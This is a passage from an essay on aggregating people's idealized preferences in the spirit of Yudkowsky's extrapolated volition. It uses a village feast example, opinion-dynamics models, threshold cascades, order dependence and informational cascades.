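Isolated endpoints avoid this influence from the past, and they are independent of one another. If Grace wants to know whether ending the feast is a good idea, it helps her to hear what Hugo would conclude after thinking carefully without her influence. If he had already adjusted to her view, his conclusion would partly repeat her own. This is a strong reason to reveal isolated endpoints when people treat each other's attitudes as evidence about a question they are all trying to answer.

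It is a weaker reason when people care about one another's attitudes for other reasons. Suppose every family, reflecting alone, would favour keeping the feast, but only for its neighbours' sake. Revealing those conclusions would confirm the families' mistaken belief that their neighbours want the feast, whereas revealing what each family privately thinks of the custom now would correct it.

This is the practical problem with the padded-cell model that Yudkowsky rejects. A person reflecting alone still has to make assumptions about other people, which can be wrong. One remedy is to reveal people's response rules as well as their conclusions, so that the families learn that each of them would stop if the others wouldn't mind. But to act on that, somebody has to work out what all the rules imply together, which leads to joint endpoints.

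People also may not accept an isolated endpoint as their neighbour's real view. Suppose Hugo feels strongly that his family should give a feast, and Grace learns that after ten years of thought he would want to end it. She might say that this is what some cleverer stranger wants, and that the real Hugo is the one who loves the feast. Psychologists have studied a similar question by asking people whether a person's gut feeling or careful thought shows what that person truly wants.

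*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults, and its answer is that it depends on whether the choice is a moral one. In the first experiment, about 1,200 people considered someone whose gut feeling and careful thought pulled in opposite directions over some action. Some of the actions were morally neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and some were wrong, such as stealing one. Participants rated how far the person authentically wanted to do it, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference either way. The *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* give the averages:

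| The action | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gut feeling favoured it | 3.44 |
| Careful thought favoured it | 3.18 |
| It was morally neutral | 3.98 |
| It was wrong | 2.63 |

People took the gut as a slightly better guide to a person's true preference than careful thought, but whether they disapproved of the action mattered much more. The difference between neutral and wrong actions was 0.91 standard deviations, about five times the difference between gut and thought. When a person's gut favoured something wrong, an estimated 51% of participants said that careful thought showed the true preference, and 15% said the gut did. When careful thought favoured something wrong, an estimated 46% chose the gut and 15% chose careful thought. Most of the rest said that the person's true preference was whatever was right.

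People tended to assume that others truly want what is good, then picked whichever mental process supported that. *The Head, Heart, and Soul* found that this pattern was stronger among people who believed more firmly that everyone has a good true self. If the villagers judge in the same way, those who think the feast is harmful will accept the attitude Hugo reaches after reflection as truly his, and those who think it is a sacred duty will say that reflection has corrupted him. Ordinary judgements of authenticity therefore cannot settle which attitude to reveal, because they depend on the judge's existing view of the feast.

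People also judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. For a wrong action, participants' average rating was 2.95 when they judged somebody else and 2.31 when they imagined themselves. Grace might find it easier to believe that reflection would make her more generous than to believe the same of Hugo.

People favour gut instinct more when asked in general terms. In one of the supplementary studies, 200 people said what would reveal someone's true preference in a decision about right and wrong, such as whether to cheat on a spouse. Of these, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% careful thought, and 11.5% whatever is good or right. Gut instinct was also the most common answer in an earlier version with slightly different wording, though the supplement gives its share as 65% in the text and about 54% in a table. The five experiments in Oktar and Lombrozo's *Deciding to be authentic* support the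 related idea that people recommend going with the gut for some kinds of decision because they associate it with being authentic.

None of these studies tested years of idealized reflection, and a gut feeling differs from a current attitude, which may already reflect a lot of thought. Still, they suggest that many people would not automatically regard the conclusion of a long deliberation as more truly someone's own, which would be a serious obstacle to any plan for announcing isolated endpoints to a real village. Yudkowsky objects to such announcements for a different reason. He guesses that even seeing the reasoning behind their extrapolated volition would hurt people, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. If he is right, people should learn each other's attitudes only inside the hypothetical reflection, where Grace's idealized self would at least understand how Hugo had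 reached his conclusion.

### Letting everyone adjust to everyone else

The best argument for joint endpoints is that they are the only option guaranteed to leave everyone correctly informed. In the first example, when Grace and Hugo learn each other's current attitudes, Grace ends up believing that Hugo is at 0 when he is at 0.5. When they learn each other's isolated endpoints, both end up with a false belief. At the joint endpoint, Grace is at 1/3 and Hugo is at 2/3, each because of where the other is, so neither would want to change position on learning the other's. Joint endpoints seem the right thing to know for people who have to share a custom and who care what the others will really want.

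The obvious objection is that the definition is circular. Grace's joint endpoint depends on Hugo's, which depends on hers. In their case this does no harm, because two equations with two unknowns have one solution. To see when this works for larger groups, we can borrow a model from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, who developed it around 1990 to describe how opinions change when people influence one another. In each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of what the people around them think and the opinion they started with. If we use the isolated endpoint in place of the starting opinion, a joint endpoint is a set of attitudes satisfying

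x_i = a_i (w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_in x_n) + (1 − a_i) u_i

for every person i. Here x_i is the person's joint endpoint and u_i is their isolated endpoint. The number a_i, between 0 and 1, is how much weight they give to other people as a whole, and the w's divide that weight among particular people, so they are never negative and add up to 1. For Grace and Hugo, both a's are 1/2, and each gives all of that weight to the other.

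With the a's along the diagonal of a matrix A, and the w's in a matrix W, the equations for the whole group become x = AWx + (I − A)u, where I is the identity matrix. The solution is

x = (I − AW)⁻¹ (I − A) u

as long as the inverse exists. For the two villagers, this gives Grace 2/3 of her own isolated endpoint plus 1/3 of Hugo's, and the reverse for him. She gives half weight to his final attitude, but his isolated endpoint gets only a third of the weight in hers, because part of what she hears from him is her own view coming back. If she is using him as a source of evidence, this is double counting. If she only wants to know what he will think when they have to live with the decision, it doesn't matter where his view came from.

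There is exactly one joint endpoint when each person either gives some weight to their own isolated endpoint or listens, directly or through a chain of other people, to somebody who does. One person who gives weight to her own isolated endpoint can determine the joint endpoint for a whole village of people who give none to theirs, if they all listen to her directly or through others. The condition fails when a group of people listen only to one another and none of them gives any weight to their own isolated endpoint. If Grace and Hugo each adopted the other's attitude, for example, any shared value from 0 to 1 would satisfy the equations.

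Even when there is only one solution, it may depend heavily on something very hard to measure. Suppose Grace gives 1% of the weight to her own isolated endpoint, and Hugo gives 2% to his. The joint endpoint is then 0.66 for her and 0.67 for him, so they mostly want to end the feast. If we swap the percentages, they finish at 0.33 and 0.34, so they mostly want to keep it. Anyone using the procedure to tell which way they would go would have to measure how much each deferred to the other to within a percentage point.

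A designer could also ask whether the reflection should include that deference at all. Yudkowsky wants the process to check whether Fred would want a given desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition is. Grace might, on reflection, be glad that she listens to Hugo's arguments but ashamed of how much she wants his approval. The procedure would then need to use the weights she would endorse, which could lead to a different joint endpoint than the weights she has.

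### Several joint endpoints, or none

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people always move part of the way towards those they listen to. Real response rules can be less orderly, especially when an attitude is a yes or no. Suppose Grace favours ending the feast exactly when Hugo does, and Hugo favours it exactly when she does. Then there are two joint endpoints, one where both favour ending it and one where neither does. At each endpoint, both are right about the other's attitude and neither wants to change. Even if we knew everything about their values and response rules, we couldn't tell which endpoint is what they really want.

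Now suppose Grace copies Hugo, but Hugo dislikes her and always takes the opposite side. If both or neither favoured ending the feast, Hugo would switch. If they disagreed, Grace would switch. There is therefore no joint endpoint, and any procedure that had to report one would report a false one.

Allowing degrees of support solves that last problem, but only technically. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grace would match Hugo's number and Hugo would take 1 minus hers, so both could settle at 0.5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one joint endpoint always exists if attitudes lie on a scale with fixed ends and each person's response varies continuously with the others' attitudes. But it is odd to call 0.5 Hugo's considered view of a funeral custom when he reached it only because he wanted to disagree with Grace. The theorem also allows several joint endpoints.

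### Working it out in rounds

Yudkowsky faces a similar circularity when a questioner asks whether the process should follow the vision of some rare, wiser group of people. The process can only determine who counts as wiser from people's own judgement of wisdom, which they might revise if they were wiser. He answers that "the order of evaluation cannot be recursive", but that it can "iterate into a steady state". Because asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser uses the word you are trying to define, you ask instead what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You then ask what definition that wiser self would choose, and carry on, keeping track of how far you have moved from your present self.

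He is discussing how to define wisdom and does not apply the method to people learning one another's attitudes, but it can be extended to them. In the first round, Grace and Hugo learn each other's isolated endpoints, and both move to 0.5. When they learn each other's new answers, they move to 0.25 and 0.75, and in the next round to 0.375 and 0.625. Each round halves their distance from 1/3 and 2/3. The method isn't circular, because each round uses only answers from the round before.

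If we start instead with their current attitudes, they move to 0 and 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.625, and approach the same joint endpoint. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the starting attitudes don't affect where people end up whenever there is only one joint endpoint. So whether people learn others' attitudes from before or after reflection matters a great deal if they hear about each other only once, but makes no difference if they keep hearing until nobody's attitude changes.

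When there are several joint endpoints, whether people first learn others' attitudes from before or after reflection can permanently affect their views. In one version of the example, Grace and Hugo each favour ending the feast exactly when the other does, and both now oppose ending it. Suppose that each, reflecting alone, would guess that the other had come round, and so would favour ending it. If the first round reveals their current attitudes, both stay opposed in every later round. If it reveals their isolated endpoints, both favour ending the feast in every later round. If only one of them favours ending it when the rounds begin, and both revise at once, they swap sides every round and never reach a joint endpoint. If Hugo instead always takes the opposite view to Grace's, while she still matches his, their views never settle from any starting point.

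The value of a steady state also differs between the two uses of the method. When the method is applied to wisdom, each round is supposed to produce a better judge than the last. Grace and Hugo only become better informed about each other with each round, not wiser. A steady state therefore means that they have stopped being surprised, but they could still both regret it.

Yudkowsky comes closest to the problem of other people's attitudes in a short reply to someone who asks whether his moral philosophy is that what he wants is what everyone else wants. He asks, "Where would be the base-case recursion?" In programming, a recursive definition needs a base case, a step whose answer doesn't depend on another step. If everybody wants whatever everybody else wants, there is no base case. Grace and Hugo have the same problem when each adopts the other's attitude. The Friedkin–Johnsen model avoids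 it when some people give weight to their own isolated endpoints.

He was less sure how to avoid another circularity. The process predicts what people will come to value, but the AI acts on that prediction, and its actions are one of the main influences on the future, including on what people come to value. In 2004 he was still working on an order of evaluation that would stop this from becoming an infinite recursion. Joint endpoints raise the same difficulty, and here the AI is one more party whose behaviour depends on where the others will end up.

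### Rawls's publicity condition

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls requires people's knowledge of one another to be accurate in this way. He describes a well-ordered society as one in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them too. This is part of his publicity condition. People choosing principles must assume that everyone will know what the principles are, which rules out any principle that would work only while most people were unaware of it.

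The condition resembles a joint endpoint in that each person knows what the others accept in the end, not what they thought before. But it also requires them to agree. Grace at 1/3 and Hugo at 2/3 know each other's attitudes exactly but still want different things, so they meet only the knowledge requirement. More than one outcome can also satisfy the condition. If Grace and Hugo each favour ending the feast exactly when the other does, they can meet it by both favouring the end of the feast or by both opposing it. Rawls uses publicity alongside several other conditions to test principles that people might choose, so he doesn't need publicity alone to determine the answer.

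Rawls also avoids the circle in a way that asymmetric reflection does not allow. The people in his procedure choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own social position, talents or particular values. Since they all have the same information and reason in the same way, he says we can look at the choice from the standpoint of one of them picked at random. Nobody has to predict the others' conclusions, because everyone reaches the same one. A procedure could treat Grace and Hugo this way only if it first removed whatever makes her stay at 0 and him move to 1.

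## When order matters although everyone's endpoint is fixed

Suppose a designer has decided what people will learn about one another and knows how reflection will change each of them. Everyone's endpoint is then fixed before anyone starts to reflect, and the designer only has to choose who goes first. Whether this choice can affect the outcome depends on what kind of thing an endpoint is.

If each person's endpoint doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks or does, the order in which people reflect cannot change where they end up. The five villagers who rated the feast will each finish at the same rating in any of the 120 possible orders, so a final vote or average will also be the same. Order affects only the ratings partway through, when some villagers have reflected and others haven't. The average rating is 7.4 before anyone reflects and 5.4 after everyone has. After only one person has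 reflected, it is 8.2 if that person was Daniel, who becomes keener on the feast, and 6.2 if it was Ben, who turns against it. A village that voted at that stage might get a different result depending on who had gone first, but it could avoid this by waiting until everyone had reflected.

Order also makes no difference to the outcome with some conditional endpoints. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, Grace and Hugo respond to each other's attitudes, but they approach 1/3 and 2/3 whichever of them revises first, because that is the only pair of attitudes at which neither would revise further. With thresholds, a group may have several stable outcomes, and order can affect which one it reaches. If a household's endpoint is a threshold for refusing the feast, reflection settles how many other refusals it must see before it refuses, but not whether it will see that many.

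### If reflection only lowers thresholds

Suppose the village begins at a resting point, and reflection lowers some households' thresholds and raises none. Households can reflect in any order, singly or together, and in between they can start refusing or go back to giving feasts. We assume only that every household eventually reflects and keeps getting chances to act on its threshold. Whatever the order, the same households end up refusing. They form the smallest resting point under the final thresholds that includes everyone who was refusing at the start. The proof has three steps.

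1. Nobody goes back to giving feasts. Imagine the first household to do so. When it began refusing, or at the start if it was refusing already, enough others were refusing to satisfy it. Nobody has gone back since then, so it has at least as much company now, and its threshold has not risen. It therefore has no reason to go back. If no household can be the first to go back, none ever does.
2. The village comes to rest. The number of refusals never falls and cannot exceed the number of households, so at some point it stops changing. Once everyone has reflected and had a chance to act, the village is at a resting point of the final thresholds.
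3. Nobody refuses unnecessarily. Let R be any resting point of the final thresholds that includes the original refusers. Suppose some household outside R starts refusing, and take the first one that does. Everyone refusing just before it was in R, and there were enough of them to satisfy its threshold at the time, which was no lower than its final threshold. So the households in R are enough to make it refuse. But then R would not be a resting point unless it included this household, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't.

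The village therefore ends at a resting point that lies inside every other resting point containing the original refusers. Only one resting point can lie inside all the others, so every order leads to it. The same argument works in reverse when reflection only raises thresholds, since households can then only go back to giving feasts. Every order then ends at the largest resting point within the original set of refusers.

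A theorem published by the logician Alfred Tarski in 1955 guarantees such smallest and largest resting points. Let F(S) be the set of households that would be willing to refuse, given their final thresholds, if exactly the households in S were refusing. A resting point is a set for which F(S) = S. More refusals never make anyone less willing, so if S is contained in T, then F(S) is contained in F(T). Tarski proved that a function with this property, on a collection of sets like this one, always has a smallest and a largest fixed point. If S₀ is the set of original refusers, lowering thresholds ensures that F(S₀) still contains S₀, so we can apply the theorem to just the sets that contain S₀. A smallest resting point therefore exists among them, and the three steps show that every order reaches it.

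Neither argument depends on households giving their neighbours equal weight. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) study which customers a company should give a new product to so that as many others as possible adopt it. They allow any rule under which additional adopters never make a person less willing to adopt. Their main model is progressive, meaning it assumes that nobody who adopts the product ever gives it up, whereas in the village this follows from starting at a resting point and only lowering thresholds. They prove that if some people wait for a while after becoming willing to adopt, this does not change who adopts in the end. A household that reflects late is in much the same position, since its old threshold may hold it back, but only temporarily.

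Chance does not by itself make order matter either. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) discuss a model in which each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each neighbour, with a fixed probability of success. The order of the attempts doesn't affect who ends up adopting, because we could toss a weighted coin for every possible attempt in advance and look up the result if the attempt takes place. The final adopters are then the people connected to an original adopter by a chain of successful tosses. So a village's extrapolated volition could have a lot of spread, in Yudkowsky's sense, even if order made no difference.

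### Five households

Order can matter when reflection makes some people readier to act and others more reluctant. In a constructed example, five households, A, B, C, D and E, all give feasts. Their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reflection will lower A's threshold to 0 and raise B's to 3. Perhaps A will decide that it can't bear to go on pretending, while B will realize how much it depends on its neighbours' goodwill. The other three will keep their thresholds.

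If A reflects first, it refuses to give another feast. B needs only one other household to be refusing, so it joins in, and then C, D and E each join because enough others are refusing. When B later reflects, it needs three others to be refusing. Four already are, so it continues to refuse, and all five households end up refusing.

If B reflects first, nobody notices any difference, because B was giving feasts and still is. When A then reflects and refuses, there is only one refusal. B needs to see three before refusing and C needs to see two, so A ends up alone. The same thing happens if A and B reflect at the same time.

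The final thresholds are 0, 3, 2, 3 and 4 in every case, so each household would respond the same way to any given number of refusals, whichever order they had reflected in. These thresholds have exactly two resting points, one household refusing and all five refusing. Which one the households reach depends on whether B was willing to follow A when C, and through C the rest, needed a second refusal before joining.

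The change can spread only if A reflects early enough for B to join in before B reflects. Even then, the others may not respond in time. The table shows what happens when B reflects at various stages of the cascade, after A has reflected.

| Households refusing when B reflects | Households refusing at the end |
|---|---|
| A | A |
| A and B | A if B leaves before D joins, all five if D joins first |
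| A, B and C | A if B acts next, all five if D acts next |
| A, B, C and D | All five |
| All five | All five |

If B reflects when only A and B are refusing, it wants to go back, but C wants to join because it sees two refusals. If C acts first, the village reaches the position shown in the third row, where B wants to go back because only two others are refusing, and D wants to join because three are. Whichever of B and D acts first removes the other's reason to act, so the result depends on how quickly people respond to each other as well as how quickly they reflect. If B and D act at the same moment, they swap places and then both want to swap back, and they will keep swapping for as long as they act together.

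Households that act one at a time always settle down. To see why, give each set S of refusing households a score:

score(S) = (number of pairs of households in S) − (sum of t − 1/2 over the households in S)

where t is a household's final threshold. When a household joins k others, the score changes by k − t + 1/2. It joins only if k is at least t, so the score rises by at least 1/2. It leaves only if k is at most t − 1, which also raises the score by at least 1/2. There are only so many possible sets, so the score can't keep rising. In the example, A alone and all five together both score exactly 1/2, so the score does not favour either result.

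Tamuz and Tessler (2013), in *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, describe the same contrast among people who repeatedly adopt the view of most of their contacts. If everyone in a finite network has an odd number of contacts, which rules out ties, opinions always settle when people update at separate times. When everyone updates at once, some people may alternate between two opinions forever. A designer who makes everyone respond simultaneously to avoid favouring anybody may therefore get no answer. In the five-household example, having A and B reflect simultaneously does give an answer, the same one as having B go first.

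Chance can also erase the effect of order. Suppose B reflected first, A is refusing alone, and D skips a feast because of a bad harvest. C may mistake this for a second refusal and refuse too. B then sees three refusals and also refuses, which gives D enough company to continue on purpose, and E follows. The village ends up where it would have if A had reflected first. If D lapsed by accident after everyone had refused, the opposite chain could leave A refusing alone. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes cascades much less sensitive to exactly who is in the group. Over a long period, it could also make them much less sensitive to the order of reflection.

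### If B turns against the change for good

In a variant of the example, reflection turns B against the change, so that it will never willingly refuse a feast, however many others do. If A reflects first, all five households refuse as before, and then B reflects and goes back to giving feasts. E now sees only three others refusing, so it goes back too. D then sees only two and goes back, and C follows. A ends up refusing alone, as it does when B reflects first.

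But suppose a household cannot undo a refusal, perhaps because it has sworn an oath at the temple. If A goes first, there are five refusals, and B can't withdraw its own when it changes its mind. If B goes first, there is one refusal. B ends up with the same private attitude either way, but when A goes first, B has sworn an oath it regrets.

The original example ends the same way whether or not households can withdraw, as long as A's refusal has spread to everyone before B reflects. If B reflects earlier, the ability to withdraw may matter. If households can withdraw, B's change of mind can still stop the cascade after B and C have joined. Otherwise, nothing can stop the cascade once B has joined, because C will always have the two refusals it needs.

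### What order dependence requires

The proof about lowering thresholds rules out order dependence in many groups. If people start at a resting point, and more support never makes anyone less willing to support the change, order can matter only if reflection makes some people more willing and others less willing.

For order to matter when people can withdraw their support, the final thresholds must also have more than one resting point. Once everybody has reflected, we can compare the village with two imaginary copies that have the same final thresholds and whose households act at the same moments. In the first copy nobody is refusing at the start, and in the second everybody is. From then on, any household refusing in the first copy is also refusing in the village, and any household refusing in the village is also refusing in the second copy. The number of refusals in the first copy only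 rises, until it reaches the smallest resting point, and the number in the second only falls, until it reaches the largest. If there is only one resting point, both copies end there, so the village must too. This is why A ends up alone in either order when B turns against the change for good but can still withdraw.

There can be several resting points only if some people's final attitudes depend on what others do, because otherwise only one pattern of stances is consistent with everyone's final attitude.

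Order can matter without either of these features if people can't undo some of their acts. Suppose that reflection will lead A to refuse feasts no matter what and B to give them no matter what, but that before reflecting, B would refuse if A did. Their endpoints are unconditional, and there is one resting point, in which A refuses and B doesn't. But if refusals are permanent, both will refuse if A reflects first, and only A will refuse if B reflects first.

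Order can matter when acts are permanent and some people like to be different, even if reflection only makes everyone more willing to refuse. Suppose neither Grace nor Hugo would refuse a feast now. After reflection, Grace would refuse whatever Hugo did, and Hugo would refuse only if nobody else had. If refusals are permanent and Hugo reflects first, he refuses and then Grace does too. If Grace reflects first, only she refuses. The proof doesn't apply here, because Grace's refusal makes Hugo less willing to refuse. If Hugo could withdraw his refusal, only Grace would end up refusing in either order.

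None of these conditions guarantees that order will matter. Suppose that, in the original example, B had needed three others all along and E's threshold had risen instead, from 3 to 4. The final thresholds would still be 0, 3, 2, 3 and 4, with the same two resting points, but A would end up alone in either order. So even if we knew exactly what everyone would be like after reflection, we couldn't tell whether the order of their reflection mattered without also knowing what they were like before.

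Two calculations are enough to find out whether order matters in a particular case, as long as more support never makes anyone less willing and everyone's threshold moves directly from its old value to its new one. The method is adapted from one in Bredereck and Elkind (2017), *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks*, which finds the order of updates that is best for a given opinion. Everyone who will become readier to join reflects first, and households join until no more are willing. Then the others reflect, and households withdraw until no more want to. No other order can leave more households participating. By the end of the first stage, every threshold is as low as it will ever be, so a household that still hasn't joined would not join in any order. The final result of any order must therefore be a resting point within the group that has joined, and the withdrawals stop at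 the largest one.

Letting the people who become more reluctant go first gives the fewest refusals, for similar reasons. If both calculations give the same result, every order does. For a village of 20 households, only two orders need to be tried instead of about 2.4 quintillion.

### People who look ahead

When people look ahead, as the hunger strikers do in Xue's model, permanent acts can also affect the outcome because someone who takes an irrevocable step may expect others to follow. Xue's two-student version shows how strong this effect can be. Each student would lose a privately known amount by leaving the square, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a little over 1. Leaving brings a gain of 1 only if both leave, so a student who would lose more than 1 always stays.

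Suppose the highest possible cost is 1.01. If the students must decide at the same time, neither leaves. A student with a cost of c will leave only if she thinks the probability that the other will leave is at least c. If both students left whenever their cost was below some cutoff c, each would leave with probability c/1.01, slightly less than c. A student whose cost was just below the cutoff would therefore prefer to stay, which rules out every cutoff above 0.

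If the students have two chances to leave and cannot return, then by Xue's formula a student leaves at the first chance if her cost is below about 0.905. She knows that the other student will follow unless the other's cost is above 1. Both students therefore leave about 97% of the time.

Letting people act in turn does not always help them avoid a result they don't want. Xue also analyses an arms race between two countries, each of which has a small chance of wanting new weapons whatever the other does. If building weapons is permanent but holding back is not, conditions that make both countries build when they decide simultaneously also make both build when they can wait and see. A country that holds back today can build tomorrow, so its restraint does not reassure the other. Xue gives a similar explanation of a scene in a draft of Mark Twain's *The Mysterious Stranger*, in which villagers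 stone a woman as a witch although almost none of them wants her dead. Throwing a stone cannot be undone, while a villager who has held back can still throw one later.

In the village of the feasts, then, an oath never to give another feast could help opponents of the custom coordinate, while an oath always to give one could help its supporters. This goes beyond the case of B's regretted oath, because the oath influences people before anyone has changed their mind. Xue's numbers aren't a good guide to the size of the effect, because the model makes the extreme assumption that leaving brings no benefit unless everybody leaves. A village might well benefit from ending most of its feasts.

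### Choosing the order in a network

In the five-household example, reflection disturbs a group that was at rest. Many computer scientists have studied groups whose rules stay fixed but who do not start at rest. Order can matter in such a group even with only two households. Suppose each has a threshold of 1 and only one is refusing, so both want to change. If the refusing household acts first, it goes back to giving feasts and nobody refuses, but if the other acts first, both refuse.

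Bredereck and Elkind give an example with six people, who change their opinion when more than half of their contacts disagree with them. Four start with one opinion and two with the other. Depending on the order in which they update, they may all adopt the majority's opinion, all adopt the minority's, or stay divided. Winning over one particular member of the minority beforehand would guarantee that everyone finished with the majority's opinion, whatever the order. This suggests a way to protect a group from order dependence, but a designer who changed real people's opinions like this would no longer be extrapolating their volition.

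The same thing happens in models where people choose from a scale of opinions. *On the Impact of Social Media Recommendations on Opinion Consensus* (Auletta, Coppola and Ferraioli, 2022) models people influenced by both their contacts and a social media platform. A single network may have several stable patterns of opinion, and the way people update can determine which one they reach.

Someone who controls the order can exploit this. Bredereck and Elkind point out that a social network could do so by delaying the posts some users see, though they don't claim that any network does this to promote an opinion. *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (2019) describes earlier work by Vincenzo Auletta and others showing that, with two candidates, a manipulator who controls when voters get information can turn a minority into a majority. A similar manipulator can turn a bare majority into a consensus,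 although this does not carry over to elections with more than two candidates. These results cover only what is possible in a model, not how often real networks are so easy to manipulate.

How hard it is to find the right order depends on what the manipulator wants. With two opinions, it is easy to find an order that gets as many people as possible to hold one of them. In Bredereck and Elkind's method, nobody changes their opinion more than twice. But finding out whether any order of individual updates leads to one exact pattern of opinions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. This problem is easy if nobody has more than two contacts.

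Bredereck and Elkind welcome this difficulty as a partial defence against manipulation. The defence is only partial because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most real cases, and a manipulator who only wants more support for one side doesn't need to solve it. The difficulty also hinders an honest critic who suspects that a designer chose the order to get a particular result and wants to check whether that result was possible at all, since that is the same hard problem.

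A third opinion makes even the simpler aim difficult. Suppose the villagers can choose a full feast, a modest meal or nothing, and each household switches when more than half of its contacts agree on a different option. Bredereck, Jacobs and Kellerhals (2020), in *Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion in Few Steps*, show that finding the order that wins the most people over to a given option is computationally intractable in general, even if nobody has more than three contacts or an approximate answer will do. In some networks, the number of updates in the best order for one opinion grows with the square of the number of people. In others, the best order requires one person to change their mind a number of times proportional to the size of the group. A procedure that sent somebody back and forth like this would be hard to defend as a description of how they would reflect.

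Order can affect which resting point a group reaches, but not which resting points exist, because whether anyone would want to leave a given pattern doesn't depend on who is asked first. Some mathematicians use "order independence" for a closely related property, which can be confusing. *Order Independence in Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2007) defines a set of rules as order independent if, when people go through an order again and again, the set of patterns that keep recurring is the same for every order. The final thresholds of the five households meet this definition, because the score rules out cycles when households act one at a time, so only resting points recur. Yet the order in which A and B reflect determines whether one household refuses or five do.

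Threshold rules have this property on every network, as *Update Sequence Stability in Graph Dynamical Systems* (2009) notes, but many other rules do not. If people stand in a circle and each updates a yes-or-no opinion based only on that opinion and their two neighbours' opinions, there are 256 rules they could all follow. Of these, 104 have the same recurring patterns in every order, in every circle of more than three people. With the other 152, order can affect where the group could settle, as well as which of those possibilities it reaches.

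For rules in general, no method can always tell whether order matters. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) credits Péter Gács with proving this and with finding a condition that guarantees order doesn't matter. In a finite village, we could still check in principle by trying every order. The same survey describes Michael Vielhaber's system, in which every cell follows one fixed rule and the order of updating alone determines which mathematical function the system computes. If people's response rules were like that, we could know exactly how each person would respond after reflection and still know very little about what they would do together.

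## When the order changes the endpoints themselves

In the five-household example, the order changed how many households refused the feast, but each household ended up with the same threshold in every order. The thresholds may also depend on the order if people form their private views partly by listening to one another. What they hear early may affect how they interpret what they hear later, so the same people can reach different convictions depending on who speaks first.

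### Learning from other people's choices

Two 1992 papers, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people can come to disregard their own evidence. In these models, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have. From then on, everybody makes the same choice. These people have changed their minds and would choose the same way in a secret ballot, unlike villagers who refuse a feast only because enough others have.

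Suppose five households want to know whether the feast does the village good overall. They start with no idea, and each gets a private clue that is right two times out of three. Two households get a clue that the feast is good, and three get a clue that it is bad. They announce their conclusions in turn, and a household whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own clue.

If the two households with good clues speak first, both say the feast is good, and everyone can tell what their clues were. The third household has a bad clue, but the two good clues outweigh it, so it also says the feast is good. The fourth knows that the third would have said this whatever its clue was, so it learns nothing from the third and weighs the same two good clues against its own bad one. The fifth does the same, so all five say the feast is good. If two households with bad clues speak first, all five say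 it is bad, for the same reason.

There are ten possible orders of two good clues and three bad ones. In one, everybody says the feast is good, and in three, everybody says it is bad. In two more, four households say bad and one says good. In the remaining four, nobody has reason to go against their own clue. When the good clues come first, the third household finishes with a probability of 2/3 that the feast is good, but it would have given 1/3 if it had seen all five clues.

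Adding more households doesn't fix this. If each clue is right with probability q, people ignore their own clue once earlier choices make the probability of one answer greater than q. Here that happens as soon as one side is two clues ahead, and that side is wrong a fifth of the time.

If the households share the clues themselves, all five conclude that the feast is probably bad, whichever clue they see first. Bayesian updating, or conditionalization, is the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. It multiplies the odds by a factor for each clue, and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

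A lot therefore depends on what "full information" includes. If the households learned their neighbours' conclusions in turn, all five could reach the wrong answer even though every step was reasonable. This could not happen if they also learned the evidence behind those conclusions. Revealing isolated endpoints would also prevent it here, because a household reflecting alone would follow its own clue, so its conclusion would reveal that clue. A household that knew everything would know whether the feast was good and would not need clues. In each case, the households would stop disagreeing about facts, but not about values.

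The households could also avoid the problem by saying how confident they are. After two good clues, a third household with a good clue would give a probability of 0.89 that the feast is good, and one with a bad clue would give 0.67, so its neighbours could tell which it had. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth*, show that this works even if people shade their stated opinions towards the consensus, as long as everybody knows how much they do it. In their model, a person states

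a = γx + (1 − γ)μ

where x is what they really think, μ is the consensus and γ is the weight they give to accuracy. If the consensus is 0.6 and someone with a γ of 1/2 says 0.5, the listeners can work out that she really thinks 0.4. Cascades can return if others hear only a rounded version of what people say.

Cheredina and Lukyanov also let people pay to search for proof that a claim is true. A search finds proof with probability p if the claim is true, and never if it is false. Suppose being right is worth 1, publishing proof is worth V, and a search costs c. Someone whose own clue leaves them exactly undecided will search if p(1 + V)/2 is at least c. One published proof would end a cascade in which everybody had wrongly rejected the claim. Informational cascades are therefore fragile. A hundred households may agree on the basis of only two clues, and a household that understood this would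 abandon the consensus on seeing slightly better evidence.

Better reasoning alone would not protect the five households, because none of them made a mistake. Ideal reasoners escape informational cascades only if the idealization also gives them one another's evidence, or enough information to work it out.

### Meeting neighbours one at a time

People often can't share all their evidence and have to respond to one another's bare opinions. Suppose Irene thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the village would be better off without the feast. She meets two neighbours whose judgement she trusts as much as her own, one at 0.6 and the other at 1.0, and each time she moves halfway to the neighbour's view. If she meets the neighbour at 0.6 first, she moves to 0.4 and then to 0.7. If she meets the neighbour at 1.0 first, she moves to 0.6 and stays there, because the second neighbour is also at 0.6.

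The neighbour Irene meets last accounts for half of her final view, while her own starting view and the other neighbour's view account for a quarter each. If she gave each neighbour's view a weight of w instead of 1/2, the two orders would produce results that differ by w² times the gap between the neighbours' views. For example, if she counted her own view twice as heavily as the neighbour's at each meeting, the difference would fall from 0.1 to about 0.04. It would shrink further as she gave her neighbours less weight, but would disappear only if she ignored them.

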